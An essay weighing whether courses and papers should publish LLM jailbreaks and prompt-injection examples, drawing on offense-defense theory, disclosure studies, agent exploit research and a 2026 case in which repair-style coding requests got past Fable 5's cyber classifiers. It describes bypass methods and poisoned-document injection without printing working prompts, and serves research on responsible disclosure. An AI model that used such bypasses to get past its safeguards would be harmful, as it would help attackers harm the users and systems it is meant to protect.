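A published attack reaches people who want to use it as well as people who want to stop it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines what determines which side gains more. It was written during a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages from 2019 because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the staged release borrowed arguments from software security, including that attackers could easily build a similar model themselves and that defenders need to know an attack to prepare for it. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that these arguments often hold for software but doubt that AI researchers can rely on them.

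Their framework covers only how publication affects misuse, and leaves out other benefits such as scientific progress. Under it, what students learn from a lesson counts as a benefit only if it helps them prevent attacks.

### What each side gains

Publishing knowledge makes little difference to an attacker who would have had it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Attackers may discover it themselves or get it from one another. Defenders may already have the knowledge too. A warning is valuable to them if a system has many hidden weaknesses and few people know about the one being disclosed, but redundant if there is only one obvious way to misuse the system.

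To benefit from a publication, attackers must also be able to understand and apply it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without more knowledge and a large investment. This factor depends on what the reader can already do, which Bostrom's distinction between idea hazards and data hazards does not consider.

Knowledge meant for defenders can help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe cite Grover, a model researchers built to write fake news so they could study the threat. Its developers found that once a detector had removed the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering before posting anything. A lesson that prints the exact rules of a company's injection filter has the same drawback.

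Defenders also need a fix. Publication may lead more people to look for one, but they may not find it if the weakness is part of the system's basic design or the attack is too powerful for any defence. Even a good fix can be expensive to deploy. Replacing a type of lock, for example, means visiting every door that has one, whereas a company can change its website in one place.

Publication most helps attackers of middling ability. The most capable would have discovered the knowledge themselves, and the least capable can't use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". Its limits depend on what the publication contains. If only a handful of leading scientists could have made a discovery, the zone includes almost every other expert. If the publication includes ready-made attack code, the zone extends down to "script kiddies", people who run attacks that others have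 written.

One publication can therefore help different people in different ways. An insight most helps capable people who would not quite have reached it alone, while code most helps less capable people, because the others can rebuild it from the description. In a lesson on prompt injection, explaining the class of failure might help an experienced criminal who had never considered attacking through documents. The sample attack would add little for the criminal but might be all that a bored teenager needs, so removing it reduces the risk from the teenager much more than the risk from the criminal.

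### A recipe and a failure class compared

Shevlane and Dafoe don't put their factors into a formula, but a simple one makes it easier to see how they interact. The net value of publishing, V, is the number of attacks it prevents minus the number it adds:

V = H × w × e × s − N × (1 − p) × c × h

The table defines the terms and gives invented values for two examples, a recipe and a failure class. The recipe is a jailbreak prompt that a small group already shares. It targets one company's chatbot, and the company can block it within days. The failure class is a newly described weakness that affects many developers' applications and has no complete fix.

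| Term | Meaning | Recipe | Failure class |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Successful attacks over the next year if nobody publishes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| w | Chance that publication leads defenders to act when they otherwise wouldn't have | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| e | Share of attacks that the fix stops | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| s | Share of affected systems that the fix reaches in time | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| N | Would-be attackers who read the publication | 500 | 500 |
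| p | Share of them who would have had the knowledge anyway | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| c | Share of the others who can use it | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| h | Successful attacks by each new attacker | 2 | 20 |
| V | Attacks prevented minus attacks added | 720 − 540 = **+180** | 60 − 600 = **−540** |

Publishing the recipe is better for defenders, although nine times as many new readers can use it as can turn the failure class into an attack. The company soon blocks the recipe, which stops the new attackers and most of the old ones. Attackers who exploit the failure class can continue all year, because each developer has to redesign an application and even the redesign stops only some attacks.

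Other plausible numbers reverse both results. If the recipe works on a model that people have downloaded, no central fix reaches those copies, and with s at zero and h at 20, V falls to −5,400. If the failure class is an old one that 98% of would-be attackers already know, publishing it adds only 20 attacks. Even if w also falls to 0.3 because many developers know about the class too, publication prevents 36 attacks, so V is +16. Indirect prompt injection, which people have discussed for years, is probably closer to this case than to the new class in the table.

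Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing several ways of disclosing the same knowledge. For the recipe, the alternative is a private report to the company. This adds no attackers, so V would be +720 if the company were just as likely to act. Publishing would be as good as a private report only if the company were much less likely to act on the private report, with w at 0.2 instead of 0.8. This is possible, since Shen and colleagues found that private reports can go unanswered. But a private report would do little about the failure class, because thousands of developers need to know about it.

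A teacher who copies an attack prompt from the internet usually has a weaker case for publishing it than the researcher who discovered it. If the company already knows about the prompt, w is close to zero and publication prevents almost no attacks. Even if 95% of would-be attackers already have the prompt, the remaining 25 readers would add 45 attacks under the table's other assumptions. Printing the prompt could still be worthwhile, but the benefit would have to come from making students better defenders, not from the fix.

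### A master key for every building

Many offices and apartment buildings have locks that open both with their own keys and with a master key. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Labs, found that someone with an ordinary key and access to its lock could work out the master key for the whole building. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003), he warned that this took little skill and left no evidence. Because the weakness was in the design, nearly all mechanical master-key systems were vulnerable, at least in theory, and there was no cheap remedy.

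Blaze knew of no simple or complete countermeasure short of replacing the system with one that had no master key. Owners could choose one of the few resistant designs, though these might not suit every building. They could use locks with restricted blank keys, but he thought this often gave only the appearance of protection. They could also give each department its own master key, so that a copied one would open fewer doors. This would limit the damage from an attack the owner can't prevent, as David C advises for prompt injection.

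Shevlane and Dafoe use the case as an example of knowledge that is hard to defend against. Giving up master keys would mean losing a useful tool, and people would have to replace the locks by hand all over the world. Blaze nevertheless believed that publication would do more good than harm. He had spent some months quietly telling the lock trade, the police and security researchers. When he saw signs that the details were circulating in the criminal underground, he decided that nobody could keep them secret any longer.

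In his essay *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), Blaze reports that most of the angry locksmiths who wrote to him complained both that everyone already knew about the attack and that it was too dangerous to publish. He dismisses the letters as inconsistent, but both complaints can be true if "everyone" means locksmiths and experienced burglars. A tenant with a grudge might be able to file a key but would probably never have worked out the method. Such tenants are in the Goldilocks zone, and the locksmiths were right to worry about them.

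Blaze's stronger argument is that customers didn't know about the weakness either. He had heard that the industry had known about it for over half a century without warning them. During that time, customers kept buying vulnerable systems while more resistant designs failed in the market. Sassaman (2003), in the mailing-list post *Master Key Copying Revealed*, describes the prevailing view in physical security that users are not the best judges of the threats they face, but leaves open whether it is correct. That view is hard to defend in the case of a school that was about to order new locks and could have acted on a warning at little extra cost.

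The balance may therefore depend on the period considered. In the year after publication, most buildings would still have had their old locks, and anyone who read about the attack could have used it. Over 20 years, informed buyers could have chosen different locks. Neither Blaze nor Shevlane and Dafoe give figures for break-ins before and after publication, so the case doesn't show whether publication helped attackers more than defenders.

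### What attackers do when a software flaw becomes public

The evidence is better for software, where researchers can count attacks. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots, which are computers with no legitimate users, put online to record attacks. They tracked 328 flaws over nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. They compared the attacks on each flaw when it was secret, public without a patch, and public with a patch.

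On average, publishing a flaw was associated with about 0.11 more attacks per computer per day, and releasing a patch with a further 0.17. Attacks can increase after a patch because it shows attackers what was wrong, and many users are slow to install it. When a flaw became public without a patch, the first attack came after 40 days on average, compared with 16 days when a patch came out at the same time. Information meant for defenders had apparently helped attackers, as it could in the Grover example.

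However, the estimated effect of a patch depends on the method of analysis. After accounting for the time since each event, Arora and colleagues found that patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, while patching a secret one still caused a spike. Only 44 of the 328 flaws were attacked during the study, so a few frequently attacked flaws could easily sway the averages. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

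*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms to compare flaws announced publicly right away (full disclosure) with flaws that went through coordinated disclosure, which the paper calls limited disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same.

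In a summary for LSE Business Review, the researchers explain that attacks also ended sooner after full disclosure. They infer that companies had adopted countermeasures faster, which made the attacks less effective, so attackers moved on. They therefore don't conclude that limited disclosure is better. But early attacks harm whoever is unprepared, and the researchers note that poorer or less sophisticated groups may suffer more. The effect of full disclosure was also larger when many flaws became public at once. Attackers may deliberately choose those times because security staff are overloaded.

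Some attackers would have found a flaw without help from a publication. A study by the research organisation RAND gives one estimate of how often this happens, based on a private stockpile of flaws unknown to the software's makers. Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), slides from a security conference, reports that other people discovered about 5.7% of the flaws within a year and that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. Over the full 14 years of data, others had discovered 40%. A steady rate of 5.7% a year would have produced 56%, so the annual figure is unreliable for long-term predictions.

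RAND could count a rediscovery only if someone made it public. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that criminals and foreign governments may have found the same flaws and kept quiet (The Intercept, 2017). Those secret discoveries matter most here, so RAND's figure probably understates how often attackers already know about a flaw. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) estimated a higher rate from more than 4,300 flaws, with 15% to 20% independently rediscovered within a year. They have since updated the paper, so this range may not be final.

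Recent data suggest that attackers use very few of the flaws that become public. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report from the security company VulnCheck, counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or 1.4% of the number published in the same period. Of these, 23.43% had evidence of an attack on or before the day of publication, down from 28.93% in 2025. The median time from publication to evidence of an attack fell from 120 days to 80, so attackers may be getting faster. But the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication held steady at about 200, even though 45% more flaws were published than in the previous six months.

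These dates are less exact than they look. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, found that most of the exploitation dates recorded for 3,758 exploited flaws were the days a catalogue listed the flaw. For 1,041 flaws, the date was a day when a catalogue processed a backlog, so the attacks had started earlier, sometimes by years. In their first measurement, 40% of the dates were for the publication of exploit code, which a data-collection program had recorded as an attack. The fall from 120 days to 80 might therefore partly reflect faster reporting.

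*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that the publication of exploit code is only loosely related to attacks. Many flaws with public exploit code are never exploited, and many attacks use unpublished code. Mosk studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected US technology firms early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws. These firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese firms, which couldn't obtain the model. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited didn't change.

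This is encouraging evidence that more disclosure doesn't have to lead to more attacks. But the disclosures were ordinary vulnerability records, which usually reveal little about how to carry out an attack, and the firms kept up with their repairs. The fall was also mainly in flaws that attackers were already using before disclosure, so the firms had probably found many flaws before attackers did. The study provides very little evidence about the effects of publishing a working attack on a weakness that nobody can repair.

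### How far this applies to LLMs

None of these studies measures attacks on LLMs. The best evidence for publication is that attacks end sooner after full disclosure, but this depends on defenders having a way to stop them. A company that runs a chatbot can block a published jailbreak on its own servers without waiting for users to install anything, so attacks may also end sooner in that case. For indirect prompt injection, publication could also make attacks start sooner without making them end sooner, because each developer has to restrict each application and no restriction removes the cause.

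LLM fixes may reveal less to attackers than software patches do. A patch arrives on the user's computer, where an attacker can study it, whereas a chatbot company can add a filter without announcing it, as OpenAI probably did in 2023. Attackers then have to test different prompts to find out what it blocks.

Attackers probably rediscover ordinary-language jailbreaks more often than software flaws, because anyone with an account can try rephrasing a request and people share what works on forums. The share of attackers who would have had the knowledge without publication is therefore probably higher than in RAND's data, though a number from one field can't safely be applied to the other. Jailbreaks that need special software or access to a model's weights may be rediscovered at a rate closer to that of software flaws.

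Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that publishing AI research worsens misuse more often than publishing software flaws does, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. For instance, criminals once used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and it would be hard to stop people from recognising one another by voice. Their argument is about people using AI to deceive others, so it doesn't transfer directly to attacks on an AI system.

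But with prompt injection, as with the telephone fraud and the master key, the feature that makes the system vulnerable also makes it useful. People trust familiar voices because this usually works, owners install master-key systems so that caretakers can carry fewer keys, and companies use LLMs because they can act on ordinary writing. In each case, defenders have to give up some convenience, so they respond more slowly than if they only had to install an update.

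Shevlane and Dafoe also advise judging a whole line of research by what it may lead to. When OpenAI withheld part of GPT-2, some people objected that its output was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda. Later models soon began to overcome this. A teacher could make the same mistake by printing a technique in full because it rarely works on today's models.

### "Attackers already know"

Researchers who study jailbreaks often have to decide whether to reprint them. *Blind Compliance* (November 2026), which links jailbreaking to research on coercive control, includes the text of one and gives two reasons in its ethics statement. First, it argues that jailbreaks are freely available and widely shared among people who make them, but that few others have studied them well, so the paper was more likely to give security researchers new ideas than to help jailbreaks spread or work better.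 Second, the authors judged that their kind of analysis could not be argued without the text.

The claim that jailbreaks are freely available is about counterfactual possession, or whether attackers would have the knowledge even without publication. It is a good reason to expect little extra harm from readers in the communities where jailbreaks already circulate, but a weaker reason for everyone else. The paper making the claim also notes that jailbreaks are not well studied elsewhere, which suggests that many outsiders don't know them. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A government hacking team may gain nothing from a paper that could help many less skilled people.

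Software flaws illustrate the difference between some attackers knowing about a weakness and all of them knowing. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise earlier research on 18 flaws that attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before the public learned of them. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. For these flaws, the fact that some attackers already knew was a very poor guide to what would happen after publication.

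If a prompt is so widely known that printing it adds no risk, the company that runs the model has probably seen it too, so publishing it won't lead to a fix. A writer who makes this argument therefore needs to offer another benefit, such as a better understanding of why the prompt works. *Blind Compliance* does offer one, but it also considers that explaining the connection with coercive control might make such jailbreaks more common and more effective. That risk is separate from the risk of reprinting a text people can already find, because an attacker may have a prompt without knowing why it works or how to improve it.

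Their second reason is more persuasive, though it concerns the benefit of printing the text, not the risk. Readers can't check a close analysis of language they haven't seen. Much jailbreak research measures how often attacks work, so it doesn't have this problem. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) used attacks from earlier work and, according to its ethics statement, introduced no new methods and released nothing that would make misuse easier.

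*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) also used published families of attack. It blurred the harmful text in an illustration, omitted harmful replies and included only the judges' scores in the public archive. Blurring the text would have little security value if everyone who might misuse it already had it. Maple and colleagues would go further and keep exact prompts and reusable templates out of public releases.

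None of the three ethics statements estimates how many readers would have had the attack without the paper. That is hard to measure, but an author could at least say where the attack text is available, whether a newcomer could find it in a few minutes and whether it still works. Publishing a prompt that is already on the first page of search results adds less risk than publishing one from a private chat group, even if "widely distributed" describes both.

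### A rule for the whole field

People also argue for publishing an attack on the grounds that someone else will publish it soon, or that one more publication adds little to what is already in print. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers disregard both arguments and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose 30 courses print the same working prompt. Each teacher can truthfully say that removing it would change almost nothing, because the other 29 courses would still have it. But if all 30 removed it, a newcomer would have to look for it outside the courses.

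Teachers can still consider what attackers share among themselves. Under the framework, a prompt is less risky to print if it already circulates on jailbreaking forums, but its appearance in other textbooks doesn't justify printing it. The distinction is less clear when researchers publish datasets of prompts collected from forums, because the same text then appears in both kinds of source.

If only one teacher follows the rule, that teacher may give up a useful example without making anyone safer. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that a field needs a legitimate and effective way to agree on its norms, and their question doesn't provide one. But a single course often loses little, because a harmless or expired example will usually do instead.

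The question is easier to answer for an established failure class such as indirect prompt injection. If every course left it out, many more developers would connect assistants to mailboxes without restricting what those assistants could do, while attackers could still learn about it on their forums, so few people would want courses to omit it. Most students would lose much less if courses left out prompts that work on current products.

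*Blind Compliance* is a harder case because it reprints jailbreak text to analyze the wording. A rule allowing this would be reasonable for prompts that no longer work, but if a prompt still worked, the rule would let every scholar interested in its wording publish another copy.

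## Whether leaving out the recipe still protects

If every course left out prompts that work on current products, readers could still learn from the explanations how attacks work. Leaving out the prompts protects people only if some of those readers lack the skill or patience to write their own. That assumption is less safe now that an AI model can do part of the work. Some bypasses are also so ordinary that describing them is enough to show readers how to use them.

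### What an agent can do with a description

One of the clearest tests of how much a description helps an AI attacker is an old one, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). Researchers gave a GPT-4 agent 15 real flaws to exploit in software that included websites and Python packages. All were "one-day" vulnerabilities, which are public but which some users haven't patched. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when it had each flaw's CVE description, and one (7%) without the descriptions.

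Fifteen flaws is a small sample, but the Wilson intervals don't overlap, running from about 62% to 96% with descriptions and from 1% to 30% without. Both rates are probably higher than they would be for flaws in general, since the researchers used only flaws they could reproduce and left out closed-source software. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial vulnerability scanners all scored zero.

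The agent didn't need a finished exploit, so leaving out the recipe would have stopped very little. But a CVE description identifies the vulnerable product and roughly what is wrong with it. A lesson on a class of failures doesn't identify a vulnerable product, so its reader still has to find a system with the weakness. Without a description, the 2024 agent had to find each flaw as well as exploit it, and it did both only once.

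Later systems are better at both steps. The same survey describes follow-up work in which teams of agents exploited unpublished flaws. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) presents a group of agents that tries to reproduce a flaw from its CVE entry and produce an exploit that others can check. Older exploit-generation programs needed an expert, the source code and days of computing, but according to the survey, an attacker can now start a team of agents with one instruction in ordinary language.

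Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that by June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had become the first to complete both test ranges that the UK AI Security Institute uses to measure hacking ability. The 7% from 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do without a description. But none of these results comes from an unskilled person directing an agent, so they don't show how much time or money such a person would need.

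### Models that write attacks on other models

In those experiments, the model attacked ordinary software. The success rates can't be applied to attacks on a chatbot, because a chatbot may answer differently on each attempt and may get a new filter between attempts.

Research on automated red teaming bears more directly on this question. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model to write attacks for goals stated in plain language. It did this better than the untrained version, including for goals that were not in its training data. The researchers also note that models which follow instructions reasonably well can write some effective attacks without special training. All the targets were open-weight models, including the one the researchers had started from, so the results don't show how well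 the method would work on a commercial service with several layers of safeguards.

Suppose 300 would-be attackers learn about an attack only from a lesson. 270 could use a working prompt if the lesson included one, but only 30 could write one from an explanation alone, so leaving out the prompt would stop 240. If a model helped 180 of those 240 write their own, leaving it out would stop only 60. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

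The same models also reduce how much a lesson adds to what attackers can already do. An attacker whose program needs only a goal doesn't need a teacher's explanation, let alone a sample prompt. Automation therefore makes explanations easier to misuse, but it also lets more people attack without them.

### The Fable 5 export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers (smaller AI systems) that block requests resembling cyberattacks. In a private report, Amazon researchers described a bypass that used ordinary requests to repair code.

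On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It also argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would essentially halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone.

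David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's side in a social media post, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He argued that only the safeguards separated the public from Mythos's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic itself had wanted the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Accounts of the warning differ. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* reports that officials spent nearly 24 hours seeking a voluntary withdrawal, but it also cites a source familiar with Anthropic's position who described a sudden 90-minute deadline.

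The order rested on a broader fear. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision followed the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Officials reportedly also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said nobody had raised this in their talks about the bypass.

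The government had a reasonable argument. If users can get a forbidden task done by asking for it differently, the barrier is less reliable than it looks, and a test on minor flaws doesn't show what the same method might do with serious ones. Officials also had to decide while the model was already on sale around the world. But they haven't said publicly that their evaluation found anything worse than the Amazon report did. Export controls puzzled even some people who usually favour them. One complained in Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026) that the order stopped even Canadian and British employees from doing research.

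Less is known about how Amazon's researchers saw their result. An Amazon spokesperson told Reuters only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. According to Financial Express, the government may have asked Amazon for its opinion of the model, in which case the researchers could have been answering a question rather than raising an alarm. The technical concern, as Kahn explains, is that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. But Herzog, the chief information security officer of Amazon's cloud business, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the model did not give adversaries significant new security capabilities.

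### Ordinary defensive work

Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped write the international standards on disclosing software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers tested the model on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. The planted flaws make the test more informative, because the model couldn't have memorized them in training.

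Moussouris argues that the requests worked because they were defensive. Programmers need a model to repair a file, explain why the repair matters and write tests to confirm that it works. She thinks nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. About 100 security executives and experts eventually signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so, and that taking them away from defenders was dangerous while rivals were advancing.

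Anthropic's own tests support the claim that the bypass revealed little. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Moussouris, who had read the report, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the research (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

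The government lifted its controls on the models in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations, after Lutnick determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day, though Mythos 5 was still limited to approved users. Lutnick said his department had spent two weeks working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026).

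By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. So Moussouris was too pessimistic about whether anyone could block it, at least in the form the researchers used. She was right about the downside, because the classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The block may not protect much either, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws.

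### When there is nothing to leave out

A teacher would struggle to explain this bypass without giving it away, because the technique, asking for repairs in ordinary language, is also most of the recipe. The researchers also had to choose the code and carry out several manual steps afterwards, but a lesson doesn't need to describe that work.

What counts as a jailbreak also depends on where the developer draws the line. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and says the reported bypass fell within that margin. A wider margin makes serious misuse harder, but it also means that more harmless requests count as jailbreaks when they get through, so a teacher can't judge how dangerous a prompt is from the label alone.

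Anthropic has started drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It proposes four criteria. The table applies them roughly to the Fable 5 bypass, which Anthropic's post does not score.

| Criterion | Question | The Fable 5 bypass | Effect of leaving out the exact prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take the user beyond existing tools? | Hardly at all, if Anthropic's tests are right | None |
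| Breadth | For how many kinds of attack does it work? | Few, according to Anthropic | None |
| Ease of weaponization | How much human effort does an attack take? | An easy request, then manual work | Large only if the prompt is hard to write |
| Discoverability | How easily can someone obtain the technique? | Very easily, once the press had described it | Large only if the prompt is still private |

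Leaving out a prompt can affect only the last two criteria, and in this case it would have changed neither by much. It would also have been unnecessary because the capability gain was low. A different bypass could be just as easy to phrase but give access to a capability no other model has. The teacher would then have to decide whether to mention it at all, because paraphrasing the prompt would be no safer than quoting it.

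### What an attacker still loses

Writing an attack from an explanation takes an unskilled person time, even with a model's help. A ten-minute delay would deter a bored teenager more than a determined criminal. The failed attempts may matter more than the delay, because a provider can see them. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 customers for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and it monitors use to shut down attacks.

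Suppose each prompt a newcomer writes has a 3% chance of working, while a published one works 60% of the time. The provider notices one failed attempt in ten and closes the account. The newcomer would then succeed before losing the account about 24% of the time, compared with about 94% for someone using the published prompt. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can't simply open another account. The provider could also recognise and block the published wording, which would soon reduce the advantage. Nobody monitors attempts on a downloaded model, so a persistent attacker can keep trying until something works.

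The model that helps the attacker may have safeguards too, so a commercial chatbot may refuse to turn a pasted lesson into a working attack. Refusals are a real obstacle for casual users, but Padmakumar and colleagues turned a safety-trained model into an effective attacker. That took programming skill and computing power, although people without either could use such a model if someone shared it. An attacker can also make a request that looks like honest work, and a provider that blocks all such requests will block defenders as well.

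If a model can produce a test from an explanation, leaving the test out of a course gives less protection. But testers also lose less by the omission, because they can use a model to produce the test for their own system. Defenders can automate repairs too. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* mentions a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, for which researchers built systems that find and patch flaws without human help.

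But attackers and defenders don't gain equally. A software company can patch a flaw, whereas a developer facing prompt injection can mostly just limit the damage. Defenders also have to follow rules on which models they may use and what they may test. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media during the Fable 5 dispute that policy binds defenders but not attackers. His company sells security products, but the complaint is fair when a filter refuses a tester's legitimate request. Access programmes for vetted defenders are one response.

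### Which readers and which harms

Leaving out a working prompt protects best against people who have little skill, won't try for long and want to attack a service whose provider monitors it. It does very little against an expert, who could write the prompt anyway, or a patient attacker who has an automated tool and a downloaded model. For ordinary software flaws, a course that leaves out the exploit but names the vulnerable product and describes the flaw may still give an AI agent enough to write the exploit.

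Whether leaving out the recipe protects anyone depends as much on the harm as on the reader. If a prompt produces only what a search engine or a weaker model would provide, attackers gain almost nothing from it. If a single success can do lasting damage, such as sending a company's contracts to a stranger, even a short delay or a few extra failed attempts could help, because the provider or the company may notice in time. An attack that has to succeed thousands of times, such as producing spam, gives defenders longer to react, but a reliable prompt also saves the attacker more work.

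A prompt is most worth withholding when it was hard to find and unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic calls such a prompt a universal jailbreak. Before the release of Fable 5, Anthropic, the US and UK governments and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, and by 30 June nobody had reported a universal jailbreak. Publishing one would give every reader a prompt that a model working from a textbook explanation probably couldn't reproduce in an afternoon.

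## Choosing what to publish, restrict and leave out

A teacher can keep an attack in the course without publishing it. The teacher can let students try it on a practice system, share it under conditions with people whose roles have been verified, or report it privately to the developer of the affected product. These options differ in who gets the material and whether anyone can take it back.

| Form of release | What suits it | Main weakness |
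|---|---|---|
| Public text | Causes, failure classes, methods of testing and repair | Nobody can withdraw it |
| Deliberately vulnerable practice system | Attacks on invented targets | Attacks may carry over to real products built from the same parts |
| Material for vetted readers | Testing tools and detailed results about real systems | Someone has to decide who qualifies, and copies can leak |
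| Private report to a developer | A working attack on a product in use | The developer may not reply, and nobody else learns from it |
| No release | Details that would help attackers and that no defender needs | The author may misjudge what defenders need |

In the Portland State University course described in *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum*, students first practice on an agent that answers questions about a database but has such broad permissions that a user can also make it delete data. They then work with a version that can run only one kind of query and accepts only letters and numbers in a username. By comparing the two, they learn which restriction stops which attack.

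In the same course's poisoned-document exercise, the planted command only fetches the university's home page. But developers of real products use the same framework and agent design, so a similar document might work outside the classroom. A practice system is safer if its attacks depend on something that exists only in that system.

Restricting a text is harder than restricting a running system. A teacher who sends a file of attacks to 30 vetted readers can't control what they do with their copies. If the attacks run only on the teacher's own server, the teacher can log what each student does and close an account.

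### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

MLCommons had to make similar decisions about its jailbreak benchmark. Maple and colleagues ask whether information merely documents a weakness or makes exploiting it much easier. They also consider how serious the weakness is, how many systems share it, whether attackers could use it on a large scale and whether anyone can patch it.

| Material | Public | Kept for authorised reviewers |
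|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The taxonomy and results for each category, pooled across systems | The particular attacks, finished prompts and code |
| Judge | Its stages, scoring rules and measured error rates | The models it combines, their prompts and the decision thresholds |
| Results for each system | An overall grade and the resilience gap | Results for each kind of harm and each category of attack |
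| Evidence | Totals and averages | Prompts, replies, human labels and individual scores |

Besides preventing misuse, keeping material private makes it harder for developers to game an evaluation. They can train against public prompts, and if the judge were public, they could also tune a model's replies to satisfy it.

Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can inspect the withheld material under controlled conditions. So far a member organisation has reviewed the attack code, which is better than no review but less independent than a review by a critic with no ties to the project. Maple and colleagues also suggest confidential appendices, secure stores of evidence and timestamped submissions, which would let researchers prove when they found something without publishing it.

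They treat every publication decision as irreversible because a team can add withheld material to the next edition but can't recall what it has already published. For the same reason, they judge material by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. They ask how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, whether the content has a lawful use, how capable the likely attackers are, and whether those attackers lack information or physical resources.

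With indiscriminate weapons, for example, the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and hard to contain, and a lack of specialised knowledge is one of the main obstacles for an attacker. MLCommons therefore expects never to publish results for this category in more detail than an average across all the systems.

MLCommons reached a different decision on child sexual exploitation, the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. Child-safety experts said that results for each system would help organisations that respond to such abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them. It adopted a member organisation's proposal that results this sensitive must come with margins of error.

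The benchmark can't yet meet that condition. Its judge makes too many mistakes and gives only yes-or-no verdicts, so a margin of error would reflect the choice of prompts but not the judge's unreliability. The researchers therefore withhold each system's results for the eleven individual harm categories. A teacher should be equally careful with a slide that ranks real chatbots based on one afternoon's class exercise.

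Judging by the worst case can justify withholding almost anything, because someone can usually imagine a disaster. The test therefore has to be limited to worst cases that are "realistic". It also leaves out the downside of withholding results. For example, a school choosing among the eight systems can't see which of them produced the most sexual content.

### JailbreakBench and open prompts

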